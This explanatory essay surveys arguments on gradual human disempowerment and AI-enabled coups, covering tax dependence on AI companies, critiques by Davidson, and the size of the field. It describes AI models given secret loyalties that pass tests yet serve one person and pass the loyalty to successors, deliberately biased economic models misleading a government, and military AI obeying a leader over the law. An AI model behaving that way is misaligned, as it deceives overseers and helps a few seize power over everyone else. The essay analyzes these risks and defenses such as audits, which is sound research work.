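In an easy-alignment future, people could lose most of their say over the economy and the state without any AI model misbehaving. There would be no fault for customers to report or particular victim for a court to compensate. Two arguments from 2025 describe how this might happen. In one, institutions gradually stop needing people. In the other, a few people deliberately use obedient AI to take power.

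### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues made the first argument in January 2025, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies, governments and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests only because they need people to take part. Elections and consumer choice help, but a government also needs workers who pay taxes, officials who carry out its decisions and soldiers who obey orders. It starts to lose all of these if it treats people badly enough.

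The history of democracy gives this view some support. Industrial countries needed educated citizens to use new technology and keep up with their rivals, which helped democracy flourish, according to the notes to *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours with the Forethought researcher Tom Davidson. Another of its interviews, *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*, discusses the implication that democracy may be short-lived. Duvenaud is one of Kulveit's co-authors.

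AI removes the need for people by doing their work better or more cheaply. At first, the organizations that adopt it succeed. Cody Fenwick's 80,000 Hours profile, also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes a financial firm whose AI traders beat human ones and politicians whose AI advisers help them win elections. Their competitors have to copy them. Years later, when nobody on a company's board can run the company without its AI, the board may try to overrule the AI and watch the share price collapse because the AI's strategy was better.

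Economy, state and culture can then drift away from what people want. Companies have less reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and governments have less reason to listen to them. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, often to hold their attention. Davidson criticizes much of the argument, including its account of culture, but agrees that one restraint on culture would disappear. In the past, a society whose beliefs made its members unproductive would lose ground to its neighbors. If machines do the work, an ideology can be terrible for people without holding back the economy that spreads it.

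Each change makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, but AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying and on persuading the public that replacing workers is good. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats permanent disempowerment as a separate kind of catastrophe, which could happen to people who remain numerous and prosperous. People are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. The second condition matters because people delegate decisions all the time. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate has not lost control of her life, since she can choose another surgeon.

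### A government that lives on AI taxes

Suppose a government collects 100 units of revenue a year, 80 from taxes on people's work and 20 from companies. Thirty years later, AI has tripled its revenue to 300, but only 6 come from people's work and 294 from AI companies. The table shows what three events would do to its budget in each period.

| Event | When work pays 80% of taxes | When AI companies pay 98% |
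|---|---|---|
| Training that costs 5 units and raises wages by 10% | Gain of 3 | Loss of 4.4 |
| A general strike that lasts a month | Loss of 6.7% of revenue | Loss of 0.2% of revenue |
| A rule that protects residents but cuts company profits by 5% | Loss of 1% of revenue | Loss of 4.9% of revenue |

In the first period, the training pays for itself. In the second, the government can afford it far more easily but gets almost nothing back, so it has little financial reason to fund it. A strike also no longer seriously threatens government revenue. But a rule that stops data centers from taking a town's water now costs the government nearly five times as large a share of its income, and the companies will surely cite this when they lobby against the rule.

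The government may still serve the public because its members care about people or have to win elections, but it no longer has a financial interest in doing so.

*Position* (2026), a paper in favor of taxing AI use, compares this situation to that of oil-dependent states, which have less reason to look after citizens whose labor they don't tax. It recommends passing the tax before governments lose their incentive to do so. Norway has large oil revenues but is still a democracy, probably partly because it was one before it found oil. This is encouraging for existing democracies, but Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and army, and a state with sufficiently capable AI might not need its citizens for this work. A tax on AI would also recreate the oil states' problem by making the government depend on AI companies for money, unless it came with rules that gave citizens a firm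 claim on the revenue.

### Taking power on purpose

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the second argument in a 2025 Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups. A coup normally needs many helpers, including officers who pass on the orders, soldiers who follow them, and other units that stay in their barracks. Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile, *Extreme power concentration*, points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. AI could change that by replacing the helpers.

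One danger is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. If an army trains its drones and planning systems to obey the head of state instead of the law, the head of state can order them to surround the parliament, and by complying they would be working as the army intended.

An AI's loyalty could also be secret. Someone inside an AI company might train a model to behave normally in every test but favor one person when it matters. If that model helps build the next one, it can pass the loyalty on, and the army may eventually install a system without knowing whom it really serves. Planting a secret loyalty is harder than giving an order because the plotter has to deceive colleagues and auditors, but it becomes easier if the plotter's company has much better AI than the people who check its work.

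The third danger is exclusive access to the best AI. Companies already use some models internally without releasing them. If one of those models could do the work of a skilled planner, hacker or propagandist, a person with sole control of a million copies would have a larger expert staff than most governments. That person could then take control of other people's military systems by hacking them.

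The plotters might not need to defeat the whole army. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken power by persuading other forces not to intervene.

A coup and gradual disempowerment require different defenses. A coup has a culprit, may be over in days, and breaks the law, so it helps to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, audit models for secret loyalties, and give bodies such as Congress access to the strongest systems. These measures would do little in the tax example, where everyone obeys the law. Gradual disempowerment leaves much more time to respond, but a response may never seem urgent.

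Dependence on AI companies can also combine with deliberate bias in their systems. In a fictional scenario in the profile, AI companies pay most federal taxes by 2032, and the president wants to block a merger between two of them. A government council consults its economic models, which run on systems that one of the companies has deliberately biased, subtly, in its own favor. The models predict economic collapse, which is believable because the government depends on the companies' taxes, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped.

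### Whether owners would keep control

Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough, contains the most detailed criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. He accepts that wages may disappear but points out that people will still own the machines. If AI systems earn nothing for themselves, all income goes to human owners. If AI systems earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money. So some people stay rich, and he expects them to keep their influence over culture and politics.

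One answer is that people can legally own something without controlling it. British tax collectors work in the king's name, but the king has little say over what they collect or how the government spends it. Many shareholders already don't know what their companies are doing. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and people who live entirely on investments have more to lose if the state stops enforcing it. A worker who loses their savings can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses theirs may go hungry.

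The example of the king partly supports Davidson, though, because kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed, and later monarchs gave up more power after seeing what happened to those who refused. Owners of AI companies would presumably also resist, with excellent advice on how to do so.

Culture is a weaker point in Davidson's case. He argues that rich consumers will decide what AI produces, but what people watch and read also shapes what they want. Obscure social media accounts run by people with very little money already influence the opinions of some very rich people.

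Davidson's objection is strong against the claim that everyone loses power but much weaker against the claim that most people do, which he accepts. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. Whether power ends up with a thousand executives or with nobody makes little practical difference to someone who owns no shares, but it matters a lot to a funder, because laws and audits could target the executives.

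Part of the disagreement is about what "alignment" means. Kulveit's side thinks the danger remains if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between people's wishes tolerably well, which is all that an easy-alignment future guarantees. They think the danger would not remain if AI reliably carried out the considered wishes of humanity as a whole.

### Whether good advice would be enough

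Davidson also expects people to have truthful AI assistants that warn them before they lose control. Only a few countries and a few dozen people lead AI development, so he thinks they could agree to stop a race that was about to ruin them all. Ordinary citizens could have assistants that represent their political interests. He adds that well-aligned AI could make better decisions than people, who are often selfish and incompetent.

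He may well be right about many decisions. But an AI assistant can tell a citizen that the government no longer needs her without giving her any way to change that. Leaders with perfect information can also fail to agree, because each wants a larger share of the gains from cooperating. Some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for life and no one controls their AI after they die.

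People may not want truthful assistants either, as the complaints about a less effusive ChatGPT suggest. Davidson explores this possibility in a part of his notes where he tries to make the best case for the other side. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models for particular customers. Most people choose assistants that play down long-term dangers and come to regard warnings as attacks on their way of life. The few who insist on the truth use AI less, fall behind economically and shrink in number. He found this more convincing than he had expected.

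Another of his reasons for not working on the problem now is that a gradual danger will be easier to understand and fix once it begins. This is reasonable for tax revenue, because any finance ministry can see who pays, but less so for culture, because people whose values have changed may no longer see anything to fix. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a further obstacle. Governments attend to visible emergencies, such as an industry's sudden collapse, and neglect the slow loss of influence behind them. Elections continue, but representatives mostly approve what AI systems recommend.

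### Whether this time would be different

The simplest objection is that people have worried about machines since the first factories, and democracy spread anyway. The usual reply is that earlier machines replaced some kinds of work and created a need for others. A power loom replaced weavers, but the factory still needed mechanics and clerks who could read. AI could replace many kinds of work at once, including the work that people would otherwise move to.

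The reply depends on AI becoming good enough at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh's accumulative path for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption needs a defense, since a society with failing institutions might also struggle to build power stations and chip factories. Progress up to December 2026 shows no sign of interruption, but it has happened in societies whose institutions still work and rely on people.

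If AI does not replace nearly everyone, the people it can't replace keep some bargaining power. But a strike by the last tenth of workers would worry a government only if it needed their work. The objection from history is therefore a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable, but not to rule it out.

### What researchers have added since

Most of the follow-up work develops particular steps of the argument. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the spiral, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. As evidence, it cites social media algorithms that have radicalized politics and shifted elections. This support is weaker than it sounds, because researchers still dispute how large those effects were.

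*Who's in Charge?* (2026) is more concrete because it studies how people use chatbots now. It suggests that long before AI works alone, people working without AI will compete against people working with AI assistants. Suppose a newspaper's columnists let an assistant choose their arguments and so can write five times as many columns. Other columnists have to do the same or lose their readers. The columns may then express values that none of the columnists would have chosen, even though they published every column themselves. If this is right, the process can begin with today's models, and researchers could look for it in fields such as journalism and law.

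Nobody yet has a good measure of how much influence people are losing. Duvenaud has mentioned an early project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, that is meant to track it. A measure would help settle Davidson's point about waiting, because governments can respond to a gradual danger only if someone notices it getting worse.

The relative importance of the routes is also unclear. In a forum post, *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration*, Hadshar writes that people often work on measures that help against only one of them. She thinks making public who is using which AI capabilities and how much computing power they have might help against several. She also found surprisingly little research on how people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and coordinate against it.

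### A few dozen people

Hadshar's profile gives the best available estimate of how many people work on extreme concentration of power through AI. In late 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people at a handful of organizations, and fewer who worked on it full-time. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on AI alignment and control at around 1,000. If "a few dozen" means 40, about 25 times as many people work on alignment and control as on concentration of power.

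The estimate covers coups and economic concentration but leaves out futures in which AI systems rather than people end up with power. Adding those would probably not change it much, because the same organizations work on both. Fenwick lists Kulveit's group (the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group), Forethought, Coefficient Giving and Rethink Priorities. Collins, in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, adds the AI Objectives Institute, where another of Kulveit's co-authors works. The number has probably grown, given how many papers appeared in 2026, but nobody seems to have published a newer count.

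As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on the subject, though it said that more money was available privately. The Future of Life Institute funded the round and describes it in *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*. It offered up to $4 million, partly to find out who was working on the problem, and chose 13 projects, from technical work to investigative journalism. The average grant was therefore at most about $308,000. The $4 million maximum is about 1 percent of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety work in 2025.

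Money may not be the main constraint. In a reply to Hadshar's post, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker wrote that the risk seemed at least as great as that of an AI takeover, and hoped that ten times as many people would be doing useful work on it by 2027. The grantmaker invited people with plans to apply for funding but warned that it would be "rough going for the first 50 people in this area".

### At the edge of everyone's job

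Each of the five adjacent communities has a reason to leave this subject to others. Ethics researchers come closest to covering it, but their funders mostly support work on accountability and civil rights, as the Mellon Foundation's list of grants shows. Such work protects individuals from unfair decisions better than it protects a population's bargaining power. National security bodies defend the state against its enemies, but a coup using AI might begin with someone who lawfully commands the army. Economists' models of full automation cover wages and output but leave out politics. Competition authorities can stop a company from dominating a market but have no say in how a government uses the AI it buys. AI companies profit from replacing human labor, and their executives are among those who would gain power from exclusive access to AI.

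Many judges, election officials, constitutional lawyers and journalists work to protect democracy from concentrated power, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Some of their work would help in an easy-alignment future. A court can declare an order illegal whether it is given to a soldier or a drone. But a soldier who hears about the ruling can refuse the order, while a drone will refuse only if someone trained it to. For coups, f might be about 0.1, because the laws and courts already exist but depend on people refusing illegal orders. For gradual disempowerment, f is probably below 0.05.

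The dedicated analysis comes mostly from the safety community. Duvenaud formerly led an Anthropic team that tested models for alignment, and Forethought treats preventing coups as a form of trajectory impact. The largest funder of 80,000 Hours is Coefficient Giving. Some of the press coverage also relies on philanthropy. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* brought gradual disempowerment to a general audience in October 2026, and its reporter has a fellowship from a nonprofit that funds AI journalism.

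So the safety community has worked on easy-alignment futures. Its members described this danger in detail, published the main objections to it and funded the first public grants. Critics are right that the effort is disproportionately small, since only a few dozen people work on a danger that some in the community rank alongside takeover. The usual defense, that the problem can be left to another community, does not work here because there is no such community. If safety funders withdrew, almost all of the specialized work would stop.

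More effort could also do harm. Hadshar warns that publicizing ways to seize power may give ambitious people ideas, or start a scramble in which each side tries to move first because it fears the other. Stricter government control over AI companies could make a coup by an executive harder but one by an official easier. 80,000 Hours ranks the problem among the most pressing in the world, but for these reasons it advises most people to keep it in mind instead of working on it directly. Hadshar considers some work safer than others. A plotter could use a detailed study of how a coup might succeed as a plan, but would find it hard to misuse an audit for secret loyalties.
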